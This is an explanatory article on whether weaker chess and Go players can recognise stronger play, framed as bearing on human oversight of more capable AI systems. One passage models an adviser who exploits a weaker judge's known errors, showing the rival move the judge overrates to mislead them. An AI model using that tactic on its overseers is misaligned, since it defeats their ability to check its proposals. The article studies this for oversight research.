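# Judging moves and finding moves in chess and Go: can weaker players recognize stronger play?

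## Finding a move and judging a move

Chess and Go players find moves, by coming up with something to play, and judge them, by assessing how good a proposed move is. The question is how much a player's skill at one can differ from their skill at the other, and in particular whether a weaker player can tell that a stronger player's move is good. People concerned with overseeing AI systems ask this because humans may have to approve or reject proposals from systems more capable than themselves. Board games are useful for studying the question because researchers can measure both the strength of the players and the quality of the moves.

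A small chess position shows the difference. The board has eight columns, lettered a to h, and eight rows, numbered from White's side. A king moves one square in any direction. A pawn moves straight ahead, White's up the board and Black's down it, and becomes a queen, the strongest piece, when it reaches the far row. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the opponent cannot stop, but many games end in a draw. In a study that the chess master Richard Réti published in 1921, White has a king on h8 and a pawn on c6, and Black has a king on a6 and a pawn on h5. White moves next and must find a way to draw.

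White's position looks hopeless at first glance, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Réti Endgame Study*. The white king is too far away to catch Black's pawn, while the black king is close enough to stop White's. White can still draw by walking the king down the diagonal to g7, f6 and e5, because each step brings it nearer to both pawns. In chess notation, with K for a king and x for a capture, the main line is 1 Kg7 h4 2 Kf6 Kb6 3 Ke5 Kxc6 4 Kf4. Black spends two moves winning the white pawn, which gives the white king the two moves it needs to catch the black pawn. If Black advances the pawn instead, the white king reaches its own pawn in time, both sides get a queen, and the game is also a draw.

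Now suppose a second player has to say which of two moves is better, king to g7 or pawn to c7. Black answers the pawn move by moving the king to b7 and takes the pawn a move later. A beginner can see that much and reject the pawn move without understanding the idea behind the king move. Comparing king to g7 with king to g8 is much harder. From either square the king is two steps from e7, where it can help its own pawn, but from g8 it ends up one row too far from Black's pawn, and White loses. The article *Reti's Position* points out that every first move except king to g7 loses. A player who wants to know why king to g8 fails has to work out most of the solution.

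Go has fewer rules than chess and a larger board. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones do not move once placed, but a player captures a stone or connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who surrounds more territory wins. A game lasts about 240 moves, compared with about 80 in chess, counting both players' moves. Most scoring rules prevent draws.

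### Four meanings of recognizing stronger play

Réti's puzzle requires move generation, which means finding a move in a position without being given any options. The question about g7 and g8 requires move evaluation, which means judging how good a given move is or which of several given moves is better. Position evaluation means judging which side is better off and by how much. Players combine all three in a real game. They pick a few candidate moves to analyze, look ahead through possible replies (search), evaluate the resulting positions, and choose a move.

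A good move is weak evidence that a player is good at generating candidates, weighing them or choosing among them, because the three happen together. White has only four legal moves in Réti's position, so a player who chooses g7 may have found the idea, remembered the study, or ruled out the other three. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, make the same point about research in general. They sorted 84 groups of recent chess studies, on humans and on programs, by the part of reasoning examined. Of these groups, 63 examined the final choice of a move and 40 the weighing of alternatives, but only 12 examined the generation of candidates.

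"Recognizing stronger play" can itself mean four different tasks.

One kind of judging is rating a position, which means looking at a board and saying who is ahead. A player who only counts squares in Réti's position will wrongly conclude that White is lost, but the same player may easily reject the pawn move to c7.

Another task is choosing between two proposed moves. The judge only has to decide which move is better, not how good each one is, and the difficulty depends heavily on the pair.

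A judge can also try to rank players from their games. A whole game offers dozens of chances to spot a gross mistake, so the judge might rank two players correctly by noticing who blunders more, without understanding either player's best moves.

Finally, a judge can accept a move after seeing how the game went. Once the white king has reached f4, the move to g7 needs little justification. But hindsight can mislead, since a player may win after a bad move because the opponent later made a worse one.

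Evidence about one of these tasks does not settle whether players can do another. Amateurs who can rank masters from their game records may still be unable to pick a master's move from a pair. Similarly, a professional who comes to accept a surprising move after the game may not have recognized its strength when it was played.

### How players measure strength

A weaker judge is a person or program that plays less well than the one whose moves it judges, so some measure of playing strength has to come first. The usual one is the Elo rating, which takes its name from Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master. It is a number computed from results, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players:

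expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and the score counts 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. A player who is 100 points ahead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 0.64. Over a hundred games, that could mean 64 wins and 36 losses or 28 wins and 72 draws, so the expected score is not the same as the chance of winning. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and 400 gives about 0.91. The ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's is 10^(d/400), so every further 400 points multiplies it by ten.

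After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where the constant K sets how fast ratings change. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and the scale itself is arbitrary under the rating regulations of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023). FIDE takes expected scores from a table, which the formula for expected score closely approximates.

Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, describe the chess scale in bands:

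| Elo rating | Players |
|---|---|
| 600–1200 | Bright beginners |
| 1200–1800 | Regular club players |
| 1800–2200 | Experts |
| 2200–2500 | Masters |
| 2500–2800 and above | Typical grandmasters, up to the world's best |

Titles follow roughly the same steps. FIDE (2021) set the rating threshold at 2200 for Candidate Master and 2300 for FIDE Master. According to the guide *All FIDE Titles Explained*, International Masters need 2400 and grandmasters 2500, and both also need qualifying tournament results.

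Go players are traditionally ranked by kyu and dan. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and move up to 1 kyu, followed by the amateur dan ranks from 1 to 7. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 dan to 9 dan. One amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, which is a free move for the weaker player at the start. Professional ranks are much closer together, perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone apart. The European Go Federation also keeps Elo-style ratings, with an amateur 1 dan at about 2100, a new professional at about 2700 and a 9-dan professional at about 2940. These ratings are not equivalent to chess ratings. On the European Go scale, a 1-kyu player is rated 100 points above a 2-kyu player and wins about 71% of their games against each other.

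The main weakness of a rating as a measure of judgment is that it comes from whole games, whose results also depend on finding moves and managing the clock. No federation rates judgment separately, so researchers have to test it directly.

### Who decides which move is right

To mark a judge right or wrong, a researcher needs to know which move was better. Early laboratory studies used problems whose solutions the experimenters already knew. Researchers can also ask a panel of strong players. For *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) asked three International Masters and two grandmasters to grade moves from 1 to 10, and also consulted two chess engines, which are programs that can play the game and score positions and moves. Their subjects, 17 experts and 17 novices, had up to three minutes to find White's best move in each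 problem. In one problem, 8 players in each group picked a familiar move that was good but not the best available, which a simple right-or-wrong score would have counted the same as a blunder.

Engines became the standard for judging chess moves because they surpassed every human player. Regan and colleagues report that by 2014, engines on ordinary personal computers had markedly higher ratings than any human. Engines can also grade far more positions than any human panel could. Regan and colleagues used four engines to analyze 726,120 positions from tournaments of 2010 to 2012. An engine measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If its best move keeps White 60 centipawns ahead and the move White played keeps only 20, the error is 40. The average error over many moves measures the quality of someone's play. In Go, professionals remained the best available judges until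 about 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol.

An engine's score is still an estimate. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) point out in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* that an engine may score one move above another even when both lead to the same result, which makes it hard to call the lower-scoring move an error. They used tablebases instead, which list the outcome under perfect play of every position with few enough pieces. Programmers build tablebases by working backwards from finished games. A tablebase makes it possible to define an error exactly, as a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Réti's position has only four pieces, so tablebases cover it and the verdict on g7 is certain. But Anderson and colleagues worked with positions of six pieces or fewer, and nobody can compute the true outcome of most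 positions in a game of chess.

Outside the tablebases, the standard for judging a move depends on the engine. A program that uses a rough rule to decide whether a king can catch a pawn will score Réti's study as lost for White, though search soon corrects the error. ChessBase's *Werner Keym* describes another drawing problem that, according to readers of a German computer chess magazine in 1983, no computer of the day came close to solving. Belle, then the world champion among chess computers, took two minutes and 20 seconds over it, and an ordinary engine today solves it at once. A researcher who graded players with one of the weaker machines of 1983 would have counted the right answer as a mistake. Engines of the same generation also differ. Regan and colleagues found that Stockfish gave values about 1.5 times as large as most other programs did, so a fixed cutoff for a "blunder", say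 100 centipawns, flags different moves depending on the engine.

There is a more awkward problem, which a stronger engine does not cure. The score of a move assumes that somebody will play the right moves afterwards. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, tried to estimate how often a human could. In his model the chance of picking the best move over the second best is

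p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ is the gap between the two in centipawns and Δ₀ describes how fine a difference the player can detect. He set Δ₀ at 10 for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. Take a line of eight moves, four by each side, with a gap of 50 centipawns at every turn. The expert finds the best move each time with probability 0.993 and gets through the whole line about 95% of the time. The beginner, at 0.62 a move, gets through about 2% of the time. Barthelemy applied the model to some 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship and concluded that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for human players. He tested no players, though, and the figures depend on his choice of Δ₀.

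*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem from the player's side: people copy an engine's move and then cannot follow it up. In the experiment, two teams played each other. Each paired a strong program with Maia, a program that imitates human players, here ones rated about 1100, and a coin toss before each move decided which partner would play it. One team used the strong engine Leela, and the other used a program that took its partner's likely mistakes into account. The best program tested in this second role scored about 66% for its team, although alone against Leela in ordinary chess it scored only about 14%. Because the weak partners were programs, the experiment shows the effect on people only indirectly, but grandmasters seem to know it from experience. Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he shares a game with a weaker partner,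 he often picks moves he knows are not the best, because they suit the partner better.

This makes it harder to score a weaker player's judgments. A club player who prefers a plainer move to an engine's first choice may be wrong about the position but right about which move would earn a club player more points. A test that scores only agreement with the engine will count that choice as an error, unless the researcher has told the player who would be playing the move.

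## What theory says about choosing between moves and finding them

### A perfect judge is a perfect player

A judge who knew the true value of every position could also play perfectly. A position's true value is whether the player about to move would win, draw or lose if neither side made a mistake from then on. The judge would check the position that each legal move leads to and choose the move that leaves the opponent worst off. If V(s) is the value of position s for the player about to move, and s′ is the position after a move, the best move is the one with the lowest V(s′), because V(s′) is the position's value for the opponent.

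Nim illustrates this method. Players take turns removing any number of objects from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. Shannon, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, contrasted chess with Nim because a simple formula gives the exact value of any Nim position. The formula uses the heap sizes written in binary, one under another. The player about to move loses against perfect play if every column has an even number of 1s, and can otherwise win. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, and the middle column has a single 1, so the player about to move can win. Of the twelve legal moves, only taking two objects from the heap of 3 makes every column even. Someone who knows only the rules and this test can find that move by trying all twelve.

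Nobody has such a formula for chess, but people have built programs that choose moves in the same way using approximate values. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, of which a typical position has roughly 30. Their program played the move with the highest estimate. It played well but had trouble in positions that it was winning easily. Many moves tied for the top score, so it kept switching plans and sometimes drew or even lost. In one game it chose a mate in five over a mate in three. The researchers had to let Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%.

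A perfect judge who knew only "win", "draw" or "loss" would have a similar problem, because each move they chose could keep the win without bringing it closer. The judge also has to know how long the win will take. A chess game can also end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, so the value of a position may depend on earlier positions. Ruoss and colleagues' network saw only the current board, so they had to add a check for repetition.

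Conversely, a perfect player can find the value of any position by playing both sides to the end and looking at the result. So perfect judging and perfect playing are the same ability in any game whose legal moves a player can list. Judging can be easier than finding only when the judge is imperfect or when someone else has already narrowed the list of moves, as in the 3-Hirn matches, where a human chose between the moves of two chess programs.

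### A judge who makes mistakes

The next example is the author's own arithmetic, not a measurement. A judge scores every move, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 50 centipawns. The best move is exactly 50 centipawns better than each of the others.

First, give the judge the best move and one rival chosen at random. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of 50√2, or about 71 centipawns, so the judge prefers the best move with probability

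Φ(50 / 50√2) = Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. This is close to the 0.73 that Barthelemy's formula gives an intermediate player for the same gap.

Now give the same judge the best move and five rivals. The best move has to get a higher score than all five, and the chance of that is

∫ φ(z) Φ(z + 1)⁵ dz ≈ 0.45

where φ is the standard normal density. With 29 rivals, which is about what a player faces in an ordinary chess position, it drops to 0.18. The judge still does far better than guessing, which would succeed about 3% of the time. But somebody who picks the better of two moves three times out of four would find the best move on the full board less than one time in five. Judging looks much easier than finding here, although the person has used exactly the same skill for both.

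The judge does worse if someone who knows the judge's errors chooses which of the five rivals to show. That person will show the one the judge overrates most. The judge then chooses correctly only if they rate the best move above all five, so their chance in a choice between two moves falls to 45%, worse than a coin toss. An adviser who wants to mislead a weaker player is trying to do this, though no real adviser knows the player's errors exactly.

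The errors may not be independent. A player who overrates their own attack may overrate it after every move, and an error shared by both moves cancels out of the comparison. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the judge's chance of picking the better move rises from 76% to 84%. Unequal errors can lower that chance. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) shows a position in which the network's estimate for a quiet rook move was mostly concentrated on a 40–45% chance of winning, while its estimate for a bishop sacrifice, Stockfish's top-ranked move, was spread across low, middling and high chances. If the error on the best move has a standard deviation of 150 centipawns and the error on the rival still has 50, the judge is right only 62% of the time. This is a problem for weaker players judging stronger ones,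 since the moves they most need help with may well be the hardest to assess.

### Proving that a move is best

A judge would not need to estimate anything if the stronger player could prove that the move was right. A short forced mate has such a proof. If White claims a mate in two, the judge needs White's first move, a list of Black's legal replies, and a mating answer to each. If Black has b replies at every turn, a mate in n moves has b^(n−1) lines to check. When White gives check on every move, Black may have only two replies each time, so a mate in five has 16 lines. With 30 replies each time, it would have 810,000.

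Most good moves do not force a quick mate, so to prove that one wins, a player needs an answer to every reply, then an answer to every reply to that answer, and so on to the end of the game. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) describes games through logical formulas in which "there exists" and "for every" alternate in this way. To prove that a drawing move is best, a player must also show that no other move wins. Refuting a move is no simpler in general, because claiming that one reply is strong means making a claim about every possible answer to it.

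No one knows a general way to make these proofs short, and complexity theory gives some reason to doubt that one exists. The theory studies how the work grows with the size of a problem, so it deals with chess and Go on n×n boards. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that generalized chess is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows exponentially with some power of the problem's size. A method counts as fast if its running time grows only as a power of the size. A problem in EXPTIME is complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no fast method, so generalized chess has none either.

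According to *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of such results, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein gave each side one king and let the numbers of other pieces grow with the board. They proved that deciding who wins from an arbitrary position is hard. Their theorem is about evaluating positions, so it doesn't support the idea that judging is the easy part of the game.

The theorem does not rule out short proofs. If every winning position had a proof that a computer could check quickly, EXPTIME would equal NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have such proofs. Hardly any theorist expects the two to be equal, but nobody has proved that they differ.

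For Go, the answer depends on the rule for ko, a shape in which players could otherwise capture a single stone back and forth forever. In 1983 Robson proved that generalized Go is EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules, which forbid only the immediate recapture. Chinese rules as written forbid repeating any earlier position. Bläser and Czerner proved that this version is harder still, complete for the problems that need exponential memory, but only when the input includes a compact description of the positions that have already occurred. The question without that history is still open after more than forty years. In chess, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's result applies when there is no limit on moves that make no progress. With such a limit, similar to the fifty-move rule of real chess, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, a class for which nobody has proved that fast methods are impossible.

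These results don't measure how hard a position is on a real board. A board of fixed size has finitely many positions, so in theory a computer can solve it in constant time, even if that constant is hopelessly large. For example, generalized checkers is EXPTIME-complete without a drawing rule, yet Schaeffer and colleagues computed in 2007 that perfect play from the normal starting position on the 8×8 board leads to a draw.

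The theorems also cover worst-case positions, which may look nothing like those in real games. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein wrote that "players would have a hard time trying to reach our board positions". A game can also be easy to judge even if it can be played out in a huge number of ways. Fraenkel pointed out that Nim games of moderate size have more possible moves than chess, but Nim has the easy test described above.

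Small Go boards give a better idea of what a complete proof involves. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) describes a program that solves small boards under a rule that forbids repeating any earlier position. The program proved the value of 5×5 Go in 16 minutes with six threads, while the best earlier program had needed more than five hours. A move that is perfect under one version of the rules can be a mistake under another. On a 4×7 board, the first player wins the whole board under the basic ko rule but only 12 points under the stricter one, and the paper identifies the exact move at which the previously published best line fails.

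### How search helps a weak judge

Without a full proof, a player can still look ahead. The player follows several lines of play and scores the position at the end of each, rather than the position right after the move. They then work backwards using a procedure called minimax, taking the highest score at each of their own turns and the lowest at each of the opponent's.

Looking ahead helps when the later positions are easier to judge. Counting squares gives the wrong result for the starting position of Réti's study, but at the end of the main line it correctly shows that the white king will catch the pawn. A beginner who looks that far ahead can get the right answer without learning anything new about kings and pawns, because the method works in that simpler position.

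If a search stops just after a queen has captured a knight, when the opponent is about to take the queen, a count of the pieces is badly misleading. Shannon saw this problem and distinguished Type A programs, which examine every line to the same depth, from Type B programs, which follow forcing lines further until the position settles down. Examining more lines does not automatically help, because taking the highest of many unreliable scores tends to select moves that the judge has overrated. Search helps when it reaches positions that the judge scores with smaller errors. If search halved the errors in the earlier example to 25 centipawns, the judge would choose correctly 92% of the time against one rival and 76% against five.

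A short list of moves also leaves more time for each. In the same total time, a player choosing between two moves can spend fifteen times as long on each as a player comparing all 30. That isn't enough to search even one turn deeper if the player follows all 30 replies, because each further turn by either player multiplies the work by about 30. Players can look further ahead by ignoring most replies, but then the result depends on whether they ignored the right ones.

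### Ranking players without judging moves

A spectator who understands nothing about chess can find out which of two players is stronger by counting wins. A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 0.64. If there are no draws, the standard error of that score over n games is √(0.64 × 0.36 / n). For the usual 95% interval around 0.64 to exclude 0.5, n has to satisfy

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / n) < 0.14

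which takes about 45 games. Even then, luck would hide the difference in about half of all such matches. A test with an 80% chance of detecting it needs nearly 100 games, and a gap of only 10 points would take about 4,600 just to reach the first standard.

Real comparisons between programs run into this limit. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, trained several versions of a chess network that chooses moves without search. In 1,000 games against the original network, one version won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. The researchers estimated a 0.94 probability that it was the stronger player, which they called short of decisive. Ratings also depend partly on the opponents, and another version that scored 53% in its direct match against the original rated no higher than it in a tournament among all the networks.

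Results also rank players without identifying which moves made the difference. The spectator who has counted 45 games knows whose advice to trust in general but cannot tell whether a particular piece of advice is a blunder.

### Policy networks and value networks

Modern Go and chess programs have separate parts for proposing moves and judging positions, so researchers can test each one. A policy network assigns each legal move a probability of being played, and a value network estimates the outcome of the game from a position. AlphaGo combined the two networks with search, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero uses a single network with two outputs, or "heads", one for move probabilities and one for the estimated outcome.

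Leela combines the heads through Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a few lines at a time instead of every line to a fixed depth. Each pass starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a new position. The policy head suggests which moves to explore, the value head estimates the outcome from the new position, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there. Moves that keep doing well get more visits. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how the heads learn from games Leela plays against itself. The policy head learns to match the number of visits the search gave each move. The value head learns to predict whether the game ends in a win, draw or loss, so nobody has to judge individual moves. Its estimates then help to train the policy head by affecting how many visits each move gets.

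Ruoss and colleagues ran Leela and AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess, with each part alone and then with both parts and search. Their tournament gave these Elo ratings:

| Program | Policy network only | Value network only | Both, with 400 search passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The value network alone plays as the perfect judge does, by trying every legal move and comparing the resulting positions. In both programs it beat the policy network. It also needed much more computation, because it evaluated all of those positions while the policy network processed only the current one. AlphaZero took about 127 milliseconds per move with the value network and 4.5 with the policy network.

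The main experiment allowed a cleaner comparison because the networks had the same design and the same teacher, Stockfish 16. The paper's first version appeared in February 2024 as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million online games and used Stockfish to score each position and each legal move. They then trained separate networks to predict the value of a position, the value of a move, or Stockfish's top-scoring move. For the comparison, they used small networks and one million of the games. The ratings below are relative to the network that predicted the best move.

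| What the network predicted | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move values | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| Position values | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

The network trained on move values outperformed the one trained on position values mostly because it had more data. Each position yields one position value but about 30 move values, and the lead vanished when all three networks learned from 40 million examples. The two networks trained to judge were still about 250 Elo points stronger than the one trained to name a move, which corresponds to an expected score of about 0.81.

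The experiment does not establish that judging is easier to learn than finding, because the name of the best move contains less information than a score. The name alone does not show whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost a queen. Ruoss and colleagues suspected that most of the gap would close if the move predictor learned from Stockfish's preferences over all the moves. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) found a different order in a similar comparison. The move predictor beat the position-value network in both sets of runs, by 1075 to 1028 and by 1467 to 1078, although the move-value network was still the strongest of the three.

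The largest of Ruoss and colleagues' networks reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, but only 2299 against other programs. Miłosz and colleagues think this evidence is too weak to justify the word "grandmaster", since online ratings are much higher than ratings from in-person games and nobody has tested the networks in slow games.

Later work has produced stronger networks without making search unnecessary. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that a new network design added more than 100 Elo points to Leela and helped it win tournaments against Stockfish. Both engines use search. Schultz and colleagues added search to a network that scores moves and reached what they call grandmaster level while considering only about 100 to 1,000 moves per decision. Without search, networks still have trouble with longer sequences of moves. The Leela network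 that Miłosz and colleagues started from, run once per move, solved 99.9% of mates in one but only 58% of mates in five.

Two of their other findings bear on how researchers should measure these skills. They trained one copy of the network on puzzles alone, which raised its score on a large puzzle set from 93.9% to 96.8%. But the copy also became about 258 Elo points weaker and lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. Finding the winning move in a position known to contain one is evidently a different skill from playing well. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network got wrong, the right move was its second choice, so it had found the move but failed to choose it over one other.

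## Thinking-aloud, memory and speed studies of how experts find moves

A chess player's move doesn't show whether they overlooked a better one or considered and rejected it. In 1938 Adriaan de Groot, a psychology student in Amsterdam who also played in international tournaments, began asking players to think aloud so he could find out. He published his results in Dutch in 1946 and in English in 1965, and much of the later research on chess skill repeats or disputes his experiments.

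### What grandmasters said while choosing a move

In the experiments de Groot describes in *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), he showed each player an unfamiliar position from a real game. The player had to choose and play a move as if in a tournament, while saying everything that came to mind. De Groot had no tape recorder, so he took notes. His players included six grandmasters, two of whom, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, had been world champions. The others included four masters, two Dutch women's champions, five experts and five weaker club players. He held the first sessions around a grandmaster tournament in the Netherlands and later ones on the ships that took players to and from Buenos Aires in 1939.

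Nineteen players worked on "position A", which came from one of de Groot's own games. White wins by capturing a knight in the center with a bishop. If Black recaptures with a knight or a bishop, White soon wins material. If Black recaptures with a pawn, one of Black's knights can no longer move safely and a bishop is shut in behind the pawn. De Groot worked out a forced win from there, but the grandmasters who chose the capture did not need to calculate that far, because they could see that White would be much better off.

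De Groot compared five grandmasters with the five experts. The table gives each group's averages, counting a move by one side as a half-move.

| | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Longest line, in half-moves | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Moves mentioned altogether | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| De Groot's score for the chosen move | 8.2 | 5.2 |

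The grandmasters looked hardly any further ahead than the experts and considered about as many moves. Yet de Groot thought four of the five grandmasters would almost certainly have won the game from there, while all five experts missed their chance. He concluded that the grandmasters could see from experience, almost at once, what mattered in the position, so they calculated more relevant lines.

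Most of the weaker players had more trouble taking the bishop capture seriously than calculating it, because it gives up a strong attacking piece for a knight. Many never mentioned it. They failed to generate the right move, whereas when the puzzle-solving network described earlier failed, the right move was usually its second choice.

These counts include only what the players said. Most of them felt that speaking slowed their thinking, and the grandmaster Salo Flohr kept falling silent. De Groot also admitted that the grandmasters tried less hard than they would have in a tournament. They seldom concentrated for more than five to ten minutes, and Alekhine ended one session by naming the move he would play if he were short of time. Grandmasters may therefore look further ahead in serious games than the table shows.

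Five players per group is also very few. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, gave position A to 48 Swiss players, 12 in each of four rating bands between 1600 and 2450. Fifteen of them chose the winning capture. The masters considered 3.2 first moves on average, and the players rated 1800 to 2000 considered 6.5. Masters spent about a minute familiarizing themselves with the position before they began to analyze, while the weakest group spent more than four. The masters' lines were also longer, averaging 5.0 half-moves against 2.9 for the weakest group.

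The groups did not differ reliably in the length of each player's longest line. The longest line, 23 half-moves, came from a player rated between 1800 and 2000. Gobet suspected that this player kept going because he could not evaluate the positions he reached, and stopped only when he got to a very simple endgame.

De Groot's finding that strong and weak players search alike does not hold across a wider range of strength, as the psychologist Dennis Holding had argued, nor does it hold in every type of position. In one set of tactical problems, masters examined 52 positions on average, while an International Master and a grandmaster averaged 23. But when Campitelli and Gobet used very complex positions, stronger players searched much more than weaker ones, and some totals were ten times as high as in earlier studies. According to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, the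 two researchers concluded that experts adjust how much they search to the position and the time available.

Even so, the amount of search explained only part of the difference in results. In Gobet's Swiss sample, ratings accounted for 29% of the variation in the quality of the chosen move, and still accounted for 18% after he controlled for how far the players looked ahead and how many positions they considered. Gobet thought recognition of familiar patterns probably explained some of the remainder, but he had not measured it directly.

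### What players remember after a few seconds

De Groot did test what players see before they start to calculate. He showed them positions for 2 to 15 seconds and then asked them to reproduce the positions from memory. Only four people took part, including de Groot. Over 14 positions, Euwe and de Groot each scored 93% of the possible points, an expert scored 68% and a weaker club player scored 51%.

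The stronger players remembered how the pieces worked together as well as where they stood. In one trial, the board was missing a black bishop because of a setup mistake. De Groot was sure there had to be one and tried to work out where. He ruled out one square after another because a bishop there would have blocked or allowed some move that he remembered differently.

William Chase and Herbert Simon extended this work in 1973, in experiments described by Gobet and Charness (2006) in *Expertise in Chess*. They tested how well a master, a strong club player and a novice remembered positions from real games and boards with the pieces placed at random. The master's large advantage on the real positions almost disappeared on the random ones, so it could not have come from better general memory. Chase and Simon concluded that the master remembered familiar groups of pieces, or chunks. Someone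 who can hold only a few items in mind will reproduce much more of the board if each item is a group of pieces instead of a single piece.

They timed the players putting the pieces back to find out which pieces belonged to the same chunk. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other and related in some way, for example by one defending another, probably came from the same chunk. Later researchers found that stronger players have a small advantage on random boards too. This fits the theory, because a few familiar patterns will appear on random boards by chance.

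A larger version of the experiment identified chunks differently. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, tested 25 players with ratings from 411 to 2166 and 25 people who could not correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. They showed each position several times and counted pieces as a chunk if the person recalled them together on two separate attempts. On positions from games, the two groups' chunks differed on almost every measure, and the stronger players had larger chunks.

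The number of chunks depends on the method, though. One participant recalled six pieces together on both attempts, so by one method they counted as a single chunk. The two-second rule split the same recall into three chunks of at most four pieces each.

### How a familiar pattern can lead to a move

Chase and Simon connected remembering a position to finding a move in it by proposing that a chunk in memory comes with other information, such as a typical move, a plan or an evaluation of that part of the board.

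A common checkmate shows how this might work. Black's king stands on its back row behind three unmoved pawns, and White has a rook that can reach that row. An experienced player recognizes the arrangement and immediately thinks of moving the rook there. The player then has to check whether the move works in this position by looking for a way Black could capture the rook or put a piece between it and the king. If Black can block the check, the player imagines the resulting position and may recognize something there that suggests the next move.

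Gobet argues in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that recognition and search alternate, and that critics sometimes miss this. A larger store of patterns can make search longer, because good moves come to mind quickly at each step. It can also make search shorter, because a player who recognizes the resulting position as winning can stop there. This may be why some of the strongest players searched less than masters did.

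When players see a board briefly and then do a distracting task, the distraction does little harm to their memory of the board. They can also remember several boards shown one after another. The original theory predicted that the distraction would make them forget most of the board, because it assumed that people need about eight seconds to store a new chunk in long-term memory. Gobet and Simon therefore added templates to the theory, which are large chunks with slots that a player can fill quickly. A template for a familiar opening might include the pawns that are nearly always in the same place, with slots for the pieces whose positions vary. It can also lead to other templates, such as one for the type of endgame that often follows from that opening.

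Gobet and his colleagues built much of this into a computer program called CHREST. It has a simulated eye, a small short-term memory and a large long-term memory, and it learns chunks and templates by scanning positions from masters' games. Each operation takes a set amount of simulated time, such as 50 milliseconds to put a known chunk into short-term memory and eight seconds to learn a new one. The researchers then give the program the same recall tests as people. Gobet and Charness report that it reproduces many features of players' eye movements and of how they reconstruct a board.

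The well-known estimates of how many patterns an expert knows also come from such programs. Simon and Gilmartin used an earlier program to estimate that a master needs between 10,000 and 100,000. Simulations with CHREST raised the figure to at least 300,000 for a grandmaster, although a related program, SEARCH, used 150,000 to represent roughly the same level. Nobody has counted the patterns in a real player's memory. Each estimate is the number a particular program needs to perform like a person of that strength, so it depends on the program's design.

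SEARCH combines pattern recognition with looking ahead. When it approximates a grandmaster, 62% of the moves it generates come from templates, 23% from ordinary chunks and 15% from slower general rules. SEARCH calculates quantities such as how deep a player of a given skill would search, but it does not play chess, so it cannot show that the moves suggested by patterns are good. Ruoss and colleagues' networks are better evidence that a program can play well without looking ahead, although they learned from Stockfish's evaluations and not from anything like human chunks.

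### How good the first idea is

If recognition works as the theory says, a strong player's first ideas should already be good. Some evidence for this comes from an experiment in which Charness, Reingold and colleagues tracked players' eye movements as they chose a move. Within their first five glances, which took little more than a second, experts were more likely than intermediate players to look at squares that an International Master had marked as important.

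De Groot's memory test gives a more striking example, though only a single case. After seeing one crowded position for five seconds, Euwe placed all 22 pieces correctly and said that a rook capture, which was the only winning move, deserved consideration. De Groot, looking at the same position, thought of the move that Black had played in the game.

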